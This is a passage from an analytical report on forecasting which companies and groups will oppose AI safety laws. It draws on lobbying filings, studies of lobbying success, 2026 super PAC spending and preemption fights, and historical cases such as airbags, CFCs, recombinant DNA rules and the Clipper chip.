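Kim and colleagues found that, among bills that presidents vetoed, opposition and requests for amendments rose sharply after the floor vote. Opponents of the RAISE Act similarly kept pressing Governor Hochul after the legislature had passed it. The study's timing is approximate because the researchers knew only the quarter in which someone lobbied and assigned the activity to the bill's latest stage. Groups supported tax and health bills most often, and opposed bills on public lands and the environment more often than most. AI safety bills probably resemble the environmental ones, since they also regulate an industry.

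Companies with more employees were more likely to lobby. When they lobbied, they were more likely than small companies to monitor a bill and slightly less likely to oppose it or ask for amendments. Large companies may therefore appear in the lobbying records for many AI bills they don't plan to oppose.

Campaign donations were a poor guide to lobbying positions. Kim and colleagues placed 218 organizations on a scale based on the bills they supported and opposed, and compared it with an existing scale based on the politicians they funded. The correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

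A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes. But many lobbying reports don't state a position. AI companies often write only that they lobbied on "matters related to" a bill, and a newer model couldn't identify a position from that any better than GPT-4 did.

### From filing to position: Nvidia

Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names three bills on chip controls: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Its lobbyists lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House offices on these bills, the annual defense bill and export rules. For its other four subjects, Nvidia reported lobbying on no specific legislation. It named no bill on audits, transparency or liability, which fits the prediction that it stays out of those fights.

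Nvidia did not state a position on any of the three bills, so the forecaster can start with how often groups that lobby on a bill oppose it. Among the positions GPT-4 identified in the text, support outnumbered opposition by 4.4 to 1. If the forecaster knew nothing else about Nvidia, support would be the better guess.

The forecaster then looks for evidence outside the report. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. A forecaster might think such an article is 50 times as likely if Nvidia opposes export limits as if it supports them. The odds then move from 4.4 to 1 for support to about 11 to 1 for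 opposition, a probability of 92 percent. The factor of 50 is a guess, but even a factor of 20 would give 82 percent.

This estimate covers limits on chip exports in general, and Nvidia's position may differ among the three bills. It also leaves out the chance that Nvidia only wants amendments, which groups in the study's text sample sought more often than they opposed a bill outright. A letter or testimony from Nvidia on a particular bill would be much better evidence. Until the forecaster finds one, Nvidia's entry should read "probably opposed, inferred," with the date and the source.

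Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter lists two of the same bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, also without giving a position. But Anthropic's policy priorities include targeted export controls on AI chips, according to Crypto News Australia's *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*. The two companies are therefore probably on opposite sides, which their lobbying reports alone do not show.

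Comparing one company's reports over time can also help. Anthropic named three numbered bills in its report for the first quarter of 2026 and 12 in the second, including the Chip Security Act for the first time. Nvidia named the same three in both quarters. When a bill first appears in a company's report, the company has probably begun to take it seriously, so this is a good time to start looking for a public statement.

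When a record doesn't state a company's position, forecasters should not infer it from the company's interests. For example, a forecaster might list Nvidia as opposed to export limits because they reduce its sales. If the forecaster then used that entry to test whether companies oppose rules that reduce their sales, it would count as evidence for the theory however Nvidia had lobbied.

### How the records mislead

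Trade associations often lobby on behalf of members who never appear in the record. Under the House guidance, an association has to name a company only if the company contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and also helps to plan or direct that lobbying. Paying dues or attending general meetings doesn't count as helping. A forecaster should look up which associations each company belongs to and record the associations' positions separately from the company's own.

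Members don't always agree with their association. OpenAI and Apple are among the partner companies of Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Chamber of Progress fought the California and New York safety bills, while OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the states' laws share. A forecaster can count Apple's silence as agreement with the association, as in the methane study. OpenAI's own statement should count for more than the association's position, though the forecaster should still note that OpenAI supports a group that fought these laws.

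It is also hard to tell from a report which issue a company spent its money on. Anthropic's single total for the second quarter covered 12 numbered bills, the defense and federal budgets, health care, energy and children's online safety. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, and had lobbied on military purchasing and its "acceptable use policy" in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Its spending could have risen because of that dispute rather than any safety bill. Meta's first-quarter lobbying covered data privacy, encryption and copyright as well as AI.

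High lobbying spending doesn't show that a company opposes regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That may be true of most of the money, but POGO noted that some of the companies favor more oversight. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and it also funds Public First Action, which advocates stronger oversight. Counting Anthropic's spending as industry opposition would therefore overstate that opposition.

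Much influence never appears in lobbying reports. A chief executive who meets senators several times a year but spends less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying isn't legally a lobbyist, so the company doesn't have to name them. The reports also leave out most of the money that companies and their leaders spend on politics. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

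## Estimating how hard opponents will fight, and where

AI companies and their backers have given election groups far more than they spend on lobbying, so some of them will probably fight hard over regulation. Their spending is weak evidence of whether they will win. In one of the largest studies of lobbying in Washington, the side with more money won about half the time.

### Money and the status quo

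Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to study typical lobbying fights rather than famous ones in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from Medicaid payments for social workers to trade with China. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified who was on each side, and followed every issue for four years.

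The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome 52 percent of the time, the side that gave more in campaign contributions 47 percent, and the side with more former officials among its lobbyists 55 percent. Chance could explain why each of these rates differs from 50 percent. Resources accounted for less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, according to Baumgartner and colleagues.

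Money still matters, but it tends to attract opposing money, so most fights are fairly even. Rich and poor organizations also often join the same side. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven fights in which they had that advantage, while challengers won five of the 12 in which they had it.

Defending the existing policy helped much more. Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. In 2000, for example, telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups asked Congress to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills. Nobody organized against them, and the House passed the bill with only two votes against. The Senate put it off until time ran out, and by the next Congress the budget surplus was gone and the bill no longer had a chance. When policy did change, the change was large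 on 27 issues and modest on only 13. Because a bill that passes is likely to change a lot, companies have reason to spend money against one that will probably fail.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how each side's chances varied with its resources and the position of the president's administration. "Few" and "many" resources here mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources relative to its opponents'.

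| Side | Circumstances | Chance of success within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defends existing policy | Few resources | 76% |
| Defends existing policy | Many resources | 94% |
| Defends existing policy | Administration not seeking change | 88% |
| Defends existing policy | Administration seeking change | 29% |
| Seeks change | Few resources | 17% |
| Seeks change | Many resources | 32% |
| Seeks change | Administration not defending existing policy | 24% |
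| Seeks change | Administration defending existing policy | 6% |

Supporters of a federal AI safety bill are seeking change, so a forecaster should start with the lower half of the table. The better starting point, 24 or 6 percent, depends on the provision. The White House has arranged a voluntary pledge on audits, so it might fight an audit mandate less hard than a release-approval requirement. The 6 percent figure is rough because the administration defended existing policy on only 18 of the issues.

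The study covers only federal policy, but three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none. Still, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after large majorities in the legislature had voted for it, which fits the finding that the head of the executive branch matters more than the wealthiest lobby. The study also predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, after which corporations and very rich donors became a major source of election money, so its finding on campaign contributions may not apply to super PACs.

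Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a less reassuring conclusion. They compared the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 top-lobbying industries with public opinion on more than 2,000 policy questions. The groups' and industries' positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Gilens and Page compared organized groups with the public, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues compared organized groups with one another, so a forecaster could accept both findings by assuming that the public usually loses when nobody organizes on its behalf. But that doesn't entirely resolve the conflict, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that having the most famous lobbying groups on a side didn't improve its chances either.

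### How public attention changes the odds

Political scientists call public attention to an issue its salience. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concludes a book on the rules for buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When few voters follow an issue, politicians have little reason to overrule managers, who have the expertise. Once voters care, politicians also have to answer to them.

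Evidence from other fields supports this. The political scientist Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and American Affairs reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Voters often notice the issues that unite all of business.

Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between an issue's salience and whether policy changed, so public attention alone is a weak reason to expect a bill to pass. This doesn't contradict Culpepper, who was writing about which side the rules favor.

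Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, recorded the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and citizen groups on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They counted a group as successful if the result was closer to what it wanted than having no new law would have been. Businesses did worse than citizen groups, especially on issues that drew more conflict. Businesses did better when few groups disagreed or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

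The European Commission starts the EU's legislative process and wants its proposals to become law, so it usually proposes only what the Parliament and the member governments are likely to accept. Most of its proposals therefore pass. A company defending the status quo starts with good odds in Washington, but in Brussels it can usually hope only to limit its losses. Resistance to an EU proposal will therefore probably focus on definitions, exemptions and dates, while resistance in Congress can aim to stop a bill altogether.

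Dür and colleagues caution that their data leave out any rule that businesses kept off the agenda, and that a group can get what it wants by luck, without influencing anyone. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen's later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, also concluded that businesses had no more influence than other interests.

Two AI cases fit Culpepper's argument. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in public, and the governor's negotiations then cut its maximum fines by 90 percent. Anthropic had been showing its draft safety bill to congressional offices for some time before Politico published it, and the company promised to revise it only after that. Neither case is a clean test, because the governor had her own objections to the RAISE Act and the pressure on Anthropic came mostly from safety advocates, not from voters at large.

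Salience also varies within a bill. Voters may care a lot about AI without having any opinion on whether an incident report is due in 72 hours or 15 days. Companies should do best on provisions like this, however unpopular the industry becomes. Culpepper returned to the argument a decade later, when politics was much louder and more populist, and concluded in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that lobbying on matters the public ignores was still "alive and well."

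### The election strategy that AI borrowed from crypto

Opponents of AI rules modeled their largest campaign on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. In the method described in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an industry raises a huge sum, spends it against candidates who favor strict rules, and gives to friendly candidates in both parties. The aim is to make other politicians worry that they will be next. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

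The method worked less well for crypto in 2026. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Fairshake said it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support losing candidates.

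A forecaster should count only the races that either side could have won and ignore a super PAC's overall record, such as Leading the Future's 25 wins in 28 primaries.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The three Fairshake-backed candidates who lost competitive general elections were all Republicans, so a bad year for that party may explain their defeats better than any backlash against crypto money.

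### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Two networks spent most of the AI money, and each had one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and on Sledge.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
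| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million personally |
| New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The gift could still have supported campaigns indirectly by freeing up other donors' money.

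An announced budget is a poor guide to what a group will spend. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put the total in their Federal Election Commission filings at $50.8 million. Unpaid pledges and money given to nonprofits that don't report their donors could explain part of the gap. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

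Estimates of the industry's total also need care because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million counts donations, while Stan's $79 million counts only what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. For predicting how hard opponents will fight, donations indicate how much donors can give, and spending indicates how much of their money the groups were willing to use on candidates.

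### The New York primary

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Stan's figure for that race is about $23 million. Both estimates are well above the $15 million Michigan Public had reported.

Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated the politician it had chosen to punish, but the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and Bores still lost. This fits the weak link between money and results that Baumgartner and colleagues found, although a group may also spend more on a candidate because that candidate is behind.

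If the purpose was to frighten other candidates, their later behavior is a better test of whether it worked. The day after the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described those who favored AI safety rules as "far from silenced." The threat also drew new money to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had persuaded him to donate to candidates who took AI risks seriously, because he didn't want a repeat of crypto's influence in 2024. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Forecasters who predict a large campaign against a bill should also expect a campaign for it in response.

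Some of that new money is controversial among Democrats. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by tech workers, has opposed some Democratic candidates, and critics in the party warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate. Leading the Future told Curi that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and that people serious about safety should therefore be building a broad coalition. Public First Action seems to agree that a law will need 60 votes. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

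### The general election and public opinion

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

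Campaign finance watchers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Polling shows that AI data centers, at least, are unpopular. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. On election day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

This is strong evidence about data centers but much weaker evidence about safety laws. A voter who worries about noise and electricity bills has no obvious reason to want audits of frontier models. Politicians may still become more willing to vote against AI companies in general, since doing so now looks popular. If Culpepper is right, opponents of safety bills should shift their efforts from elections and floor votes to less visible settings, such as committee drafting, negotiations with governors and agency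 rulemaking.

### Choosing a forum

Opponents choose a forum partly by how much it costs to fight there. Suppose a state law would cost a trade association's members $50 million. A letter asking the governor for a veto might take $5,000 of staff time, so it is worth sending even if it raises the chance of a veto by only 0.01 percentage points. A $5 million advertising campaign would have to raise that chance by 10 percentage points to be worth running. Veto letters will therefore be common even if they rarely work, and a letter alone is poor evidence that its sender will fight hard. Paid advertising, a lawsuit or a super PAC is much better evidence.

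Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law enacted in 2026, is a small example. The trade association CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing on March 4 and asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto on May 7, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment." Lamont, a Democrat, signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A forecaster could have predicted the veto request with near certainty from CCIA's testimony, but that would not have helped predict Lamont's decision.

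CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Fighting them one at a time is expensive, while a single federal law that preempted them would settle many fights at once. This is why preemption was the central demand of the industry's super PACs, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all from higher tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. That estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

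### How preemption reverses the sides

Technology companies defend the status quo when a state considers a safety law, but they seek change when Congress considers overriding state laws. The groups that usually ask for regulation then resist. States defend their powers, while unions and consumer groups defend protections they have already won.

| Proposal | Who seeks change | Who is likely to resist |
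|---|---|---|
| New state safety law | Safety advocates, and often unions | Technology companies and their trade associations |
| Federal law that overrides state laws | Technology companies and the White House | States, unions, consumer groups and safety advocates |
| Federal law that lets stricter state laws stand | Safety advocates | Technology companies that wanted one national rule |

The reversal matters because, in the study of 98 issues, even well-funded challengers usually failed. One such challenge was the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. Counting lobbyists would not have predicted that margin, but asking who was defending existing law would at least have suggested the right outcome.

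The campaign for preemption then moved to the executive branch. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law more expensive for the state to keep. The Justice Department later applied this kind of pressure by joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

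On March 20, 2026, the White House brought preemption back to Congress, publishing a framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that an administration's support for change cuts the defenders' chance of holding out for two years from 88 percent to 29 percent. The states' defenders have held out so far despite those odds, but the two years don't end until March 2028.

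The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, an approach called floor preemption. The timing suggests that the election strengthened supporters of state laws, but Trahan could also have been responding to months of objections from states and advocacy groups.

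Floor preemption should shift the resistance again. States and unions would have much less to lose, while companies would get new federal duties without relief from stricter state ones. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the original bill, even though that bill offered the industry more. Trade associations will probably either oppose the revised bill or, with less effort, hedge by supporting federal rules in general while lobbying to restore the old clause, which could easily be mistaken for support.

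### After a law passes

Once a rule is enacted, it becomes the status quo, and its opponents must seek change themselves. They often keep trying. Lobbying continued on 87 of the 98 issues after the first two years. In 1997, for example, the Interior Department limited how much land mining companies could use to process ore at each claim. The industry asked Congress to overturn the limit and won only an exemption for one mine in Washington State. After a new president took office in 2001, his appointees withdrew the limit.

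The European Union's AI Act shows how opponents can win time. The act became law in 2024 and set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, moved the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

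The companies' letter may not have been decisive. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which gave officials who supported the act a reason to accept a delay. But the case fits the findings of Dür and colleagues, because the companies succeeded once the Commission proposed the change. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance that a law's start date is delayed separately from the chance that the law is repealed. For EU laws, the best early sign of a delay is a Commission proposal to reopen the text.

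## Checking the method against past technology fights

The companies that asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act would have had to comply with it, so a forecaster could have predicted their opposition from the text of the law. Older technology fights show how often such predictions work, because historians have recorded who fought, who changed sides and how each fight ended.

### The test

The test uses one rule. Organized groups are expected to oppose a measure if they would lose money, sales or jobs because of it, or would need permission to continue their work. Everyone else is expected to support it or stay out. This is cruder than analyzing a bill provision by provision, because it ignores who gains and how much pressure a company feels, but its mistakes show what a forecaster needs to add.

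A group on the predicted list counts as a hit if it opposed the measure and as a false alarm if it supported the measure or stayed out. A group that opposed the measure but wasn't on the list counts as a miss. Groups that weren't on the list and did nothing don't count, because there are thousands of them for any bill and counting them would make any rule look accurate.

The test covers only seven measures. Historians write mostly about loud fights and rarely about rules that companies quietly accepted, so these cases can't show how often companies that would pay for a measure do nothing to oppose it. Anyone making the predictions now also already knows who fought. Applying the same prediction rule to every case reduces this hindsight bias but doesn't correct for the missing quiet cases.

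### Cars and airbags

In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to let the government set safety standards for new cars. The method predicts that carmakers would oppose this, and they did. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors blamed accidents on drivers and bad roads, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Time reported that Ford's vice president, John Bugas, proposed to the Senate that spring that the companies instead police themselves through a board of four car-company presidents and an outside chairman.

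The resistance probably made the law stricter. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had attacked General Motors over its Corvair, and the company hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something discreditable about him. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021) describes how two men followed Nader into the Capitol in February 1966. When a committee aide heard about it, he told the chairman, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." General Motors' president apologized at a hearing broadcast live on national television. President Johnson had proposed allowing the government to set safety standards, and Congress required it to. No one in either chamber voted against the bill in a recorded vote.

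The carmakers stopped opposing the law only when they saw they were losing, according to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*. They then said they supported it as long as the government was "reasonable" about the standards. Meckling's model predicts this kind of hedging from companies under strong pressure. The carmakers also hired Thomas Mann, a former senior State Department official and a friend of Johnson's, to represent them while the agency wrote the standards.

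The next fight lasted more than 20 years. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring new cars to have passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The method predicts opposition from carmakers, and also from the United Auto Workers, because more expensive cars could mean fewer jobs.

Carmakers fought the requirement for most of that time. The Supreme Court wrote in a 1983 ruling that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag." The Court counted about 60 notices in which the government had imposed, changed, dropped, restored and again dropped the requirement.

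Cost was the industry's main argument. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, collected estimates of what an airbag system would add to the price of a car. Between 1976 and 1982, carmakers' estimates averaged $1,032 in 2002 dollars, while those from regulators, insurers and others averaged $474. Much of the gap came from assumptions about volume. In 1982 Ford put the price at $828 if it made 200,000 airbag cars and $235 if nearly every car had one. Carmakers had some reason to assume low volumes, because the requirement let them install cheaper automatic belts instead. Later studies for the government priced real airbags by taking them apart, and most results were between $280 and $670 in 2002 dollars. A forecaster who accepted the industry's figures would have named the right opponents but expected them to fight longer than they did.

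Insurers were the carmakers' main adversaries. They paid for many of the injuries that airbags would prevent, and in 1977 the government estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed the requirement. General Motors had urged the repeal in a letter to the White House budget office, quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. State Farm and an insurers' association sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't justified the repeal. The fight had organized interests on both sides, so it counts as interest group politics in Wilson's table. The insurers' opposition to the carmakers would have been hard to foresee from the earlier fight, because Nader had accused insurers in 1965 of helping to pay for safety groups that blamed drivers.

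The rule wrongly predicted that the union would resist. Nader noted in *Small Questions* that the United Auto Workers sided with State Farm, while Ford and General Motors sided with the government. The rule also failed to predict opposition from Consumer Alert, a group that didn't sell cars but joined the carmakers in asking the Supreme Court to let the repeal stand.

Unorganized drivers did more damage to the passive restraint requirement than Consumer Alert did. As an interim step, the government let carmakers install an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Many drivers disconnected the wires, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring the device. Two years later the transportation secretary suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. A forecaster who tracks only organizations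 would have missed the reason the requirement stalled.

In 1984 the government brought the requirement back, but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers had once opposed such laws, but now they campaigned for them in state legislatures to get the requirement dropped.

Too few states met the condition, and by then customers had begun to want airbags. The three Detroit companies sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. When Congress required airbags in 1991, most of the companies were already installing them. The resistance ended because airbags had become cheaper and more popular, changes that can't be found by reading the text of a rule.

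### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that were used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays and make foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The rule predicts that the companies that made CFCs, and those that used them in their products, would oppose limits.

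This was mostly right for 12 years. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, owned more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that the industries depending on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its limits beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organize producers and users into a lobbying group called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

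In 1980, while it was fighting limits on CFCs, DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to endorse the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. It was unusually friendly to environmental laws in general but resisted rules on its own products. A forecaster who relied on DuPont's reputation would have wrongly predicted that it would accept limits on CFCs, and one who relied on its fight over CFCs would have wrongly predicted that it would oppose Superfund.

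In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont each announced that they would support international limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) gives an economic explanation. CFCs had earned little since the 1970s, when the United States banned most aerosol uses and left producers with spare factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. If a substitute sold for seven times the price and customers bought a third as much of it, revenue would more than double. But customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a government to limit the supply.

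DuPont also had a reason to want a treaty and not just an American law. DuPont and other American producers had lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban on aerosol uses, while European companies kept selling. This resembles Kennard's finding that companies are less willing to support domestic rules when foreign rivals are exempt.

DuPont gave a different account in its 1986 position statement, which said that waiting for more research had made sense while world production wasn't growing. By the mid-1980s it was growing again, and DuPont's own scientists calculated in 1986 that continued growth would significantly deplete the ozone layer. The 1985 discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica had also alarmed the public, and one of those scientists believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. All of these reasons favored the switch,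 so its timing can't show which mattered most. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when there was no regulation in sight to create a market for them. This suggests that the scientific evidence alone would not have been enough, though the evidence also looked weaker then.

A forecaster in 1985 could have known that CFCs earned little and that DuPont had worked on substitutes, and could have guessed that DuPont would be among the first to change sides. The date of that switch would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on the ozone hole.

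After the switch, the argument was about how fast to cut production. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end it within ten years, and DuPont preferred 20 to 30. European producers accepted only limits that allowed some growth. The 1987 Montreal treaty froze production at 1986 levels and then required cuts reaching 50 percent by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont later committed to a complete phaseout by about 2000, as Glas explained on the company's behalf in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

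### The scientists who resisted genetic engineering laws

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers paused some of these experiments until they understood the dangers, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later wrote safety guidelines for the research it funded. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a law that covered everyone. His bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

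The rule correctly predicts opposition from universities and their scientists, who would have needed licenses, but only because it counts needing permission as a burden. A forecaster who looked for industries with money at stake would have found little to explain the fight. Drug companies might also have needed licenses, but scientists led the resistance, so the scorecard below omits the companies.

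Some of the most effective opponents of Kennedy's bill had been among the first to warn about the research. Walter Sullivan, a science journalist, reported at the time that new findings had convinced a number of them that the research could be done safely. They then worked hard to remove the bill's strictest parts. Legislators could not easily dismiss them as careless, because these scientists had asked for caution when it slowed their own work.

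The scientists also won in New York. The legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977, citing academic freedom. The veto came after "furious lobbying" by biologists such as Norton Zinder, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The biologists' profession had no campaign fund, yet it got a governor's veto, as technology companies did with SB 1047.

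Cities, including Cambridge, were considering their own restrictions, and scientists feared a federal law that let local governments be stricter. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules. It backed a House bill by Representative Paul Rogers that had strong language on federal standards, and withdrew its support when an amendment softened that language. The method would therefore have wrongly predicted resistance from Harvard for as long as the bill protected it from Cambridge's restrictions. Some professors who thought the public had a right to check their research kept quiet while administrators lobbied, so the university seemed more united than it was.

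It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered in Congress. Kennedy put off action on the bill in September 1977, and the legislation got no further than a House committee, partly because the committee's chairman and the subcommittee's chairman disliked each other. A milder bill in 1978 would have extended the NIH guidelines to private research for two years. Its drafters had worked with NIH's director to find terms everyone could accept. Zimmerman wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that some scientists had wrongly assumed any federal role would mean repression. Congress passed neither bill. The 1978 attempt suggests that a harsh first bill can leave opponents suspicious of a milder second one, the opposite of what happened with SB 1047 and SB 53.

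### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that phone makers use the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the government decrypt them with copies of the keys held by officials, an arrangement called key escrow. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption. The method predicts opposition from computer and software companies because they would lose foreign sales.

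The companies did oppose both policies, but so did many groups with nothing to sell. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* (2015) describes an alliance of industry groups, privacy advocates and security experts from across the political spectrum. The rule would not have predicted opposition from the privacy advocates or the security experts. Companies wanted customers abroad and privacy advocates didn't want officials to have the keys, so they could oppose the same chip without agreeing about much else.

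The security experts supplied arguments that neither ally could have made as well. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze lists some of them. Criminals had no reason to use encryption that the government had announced it could break. Someone might steal the database of keys. Clipper required expensive hardware just as software was becoming good enough to do the job. The National Security Agency had also designed the chip's encryption method in secret, so outsiders couldn't check it.

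The method wrongly predicted that AT&T would resist. AT&T built a phone device around the chip, so it had a product ready to sell and stood to benefit from the government's standard.

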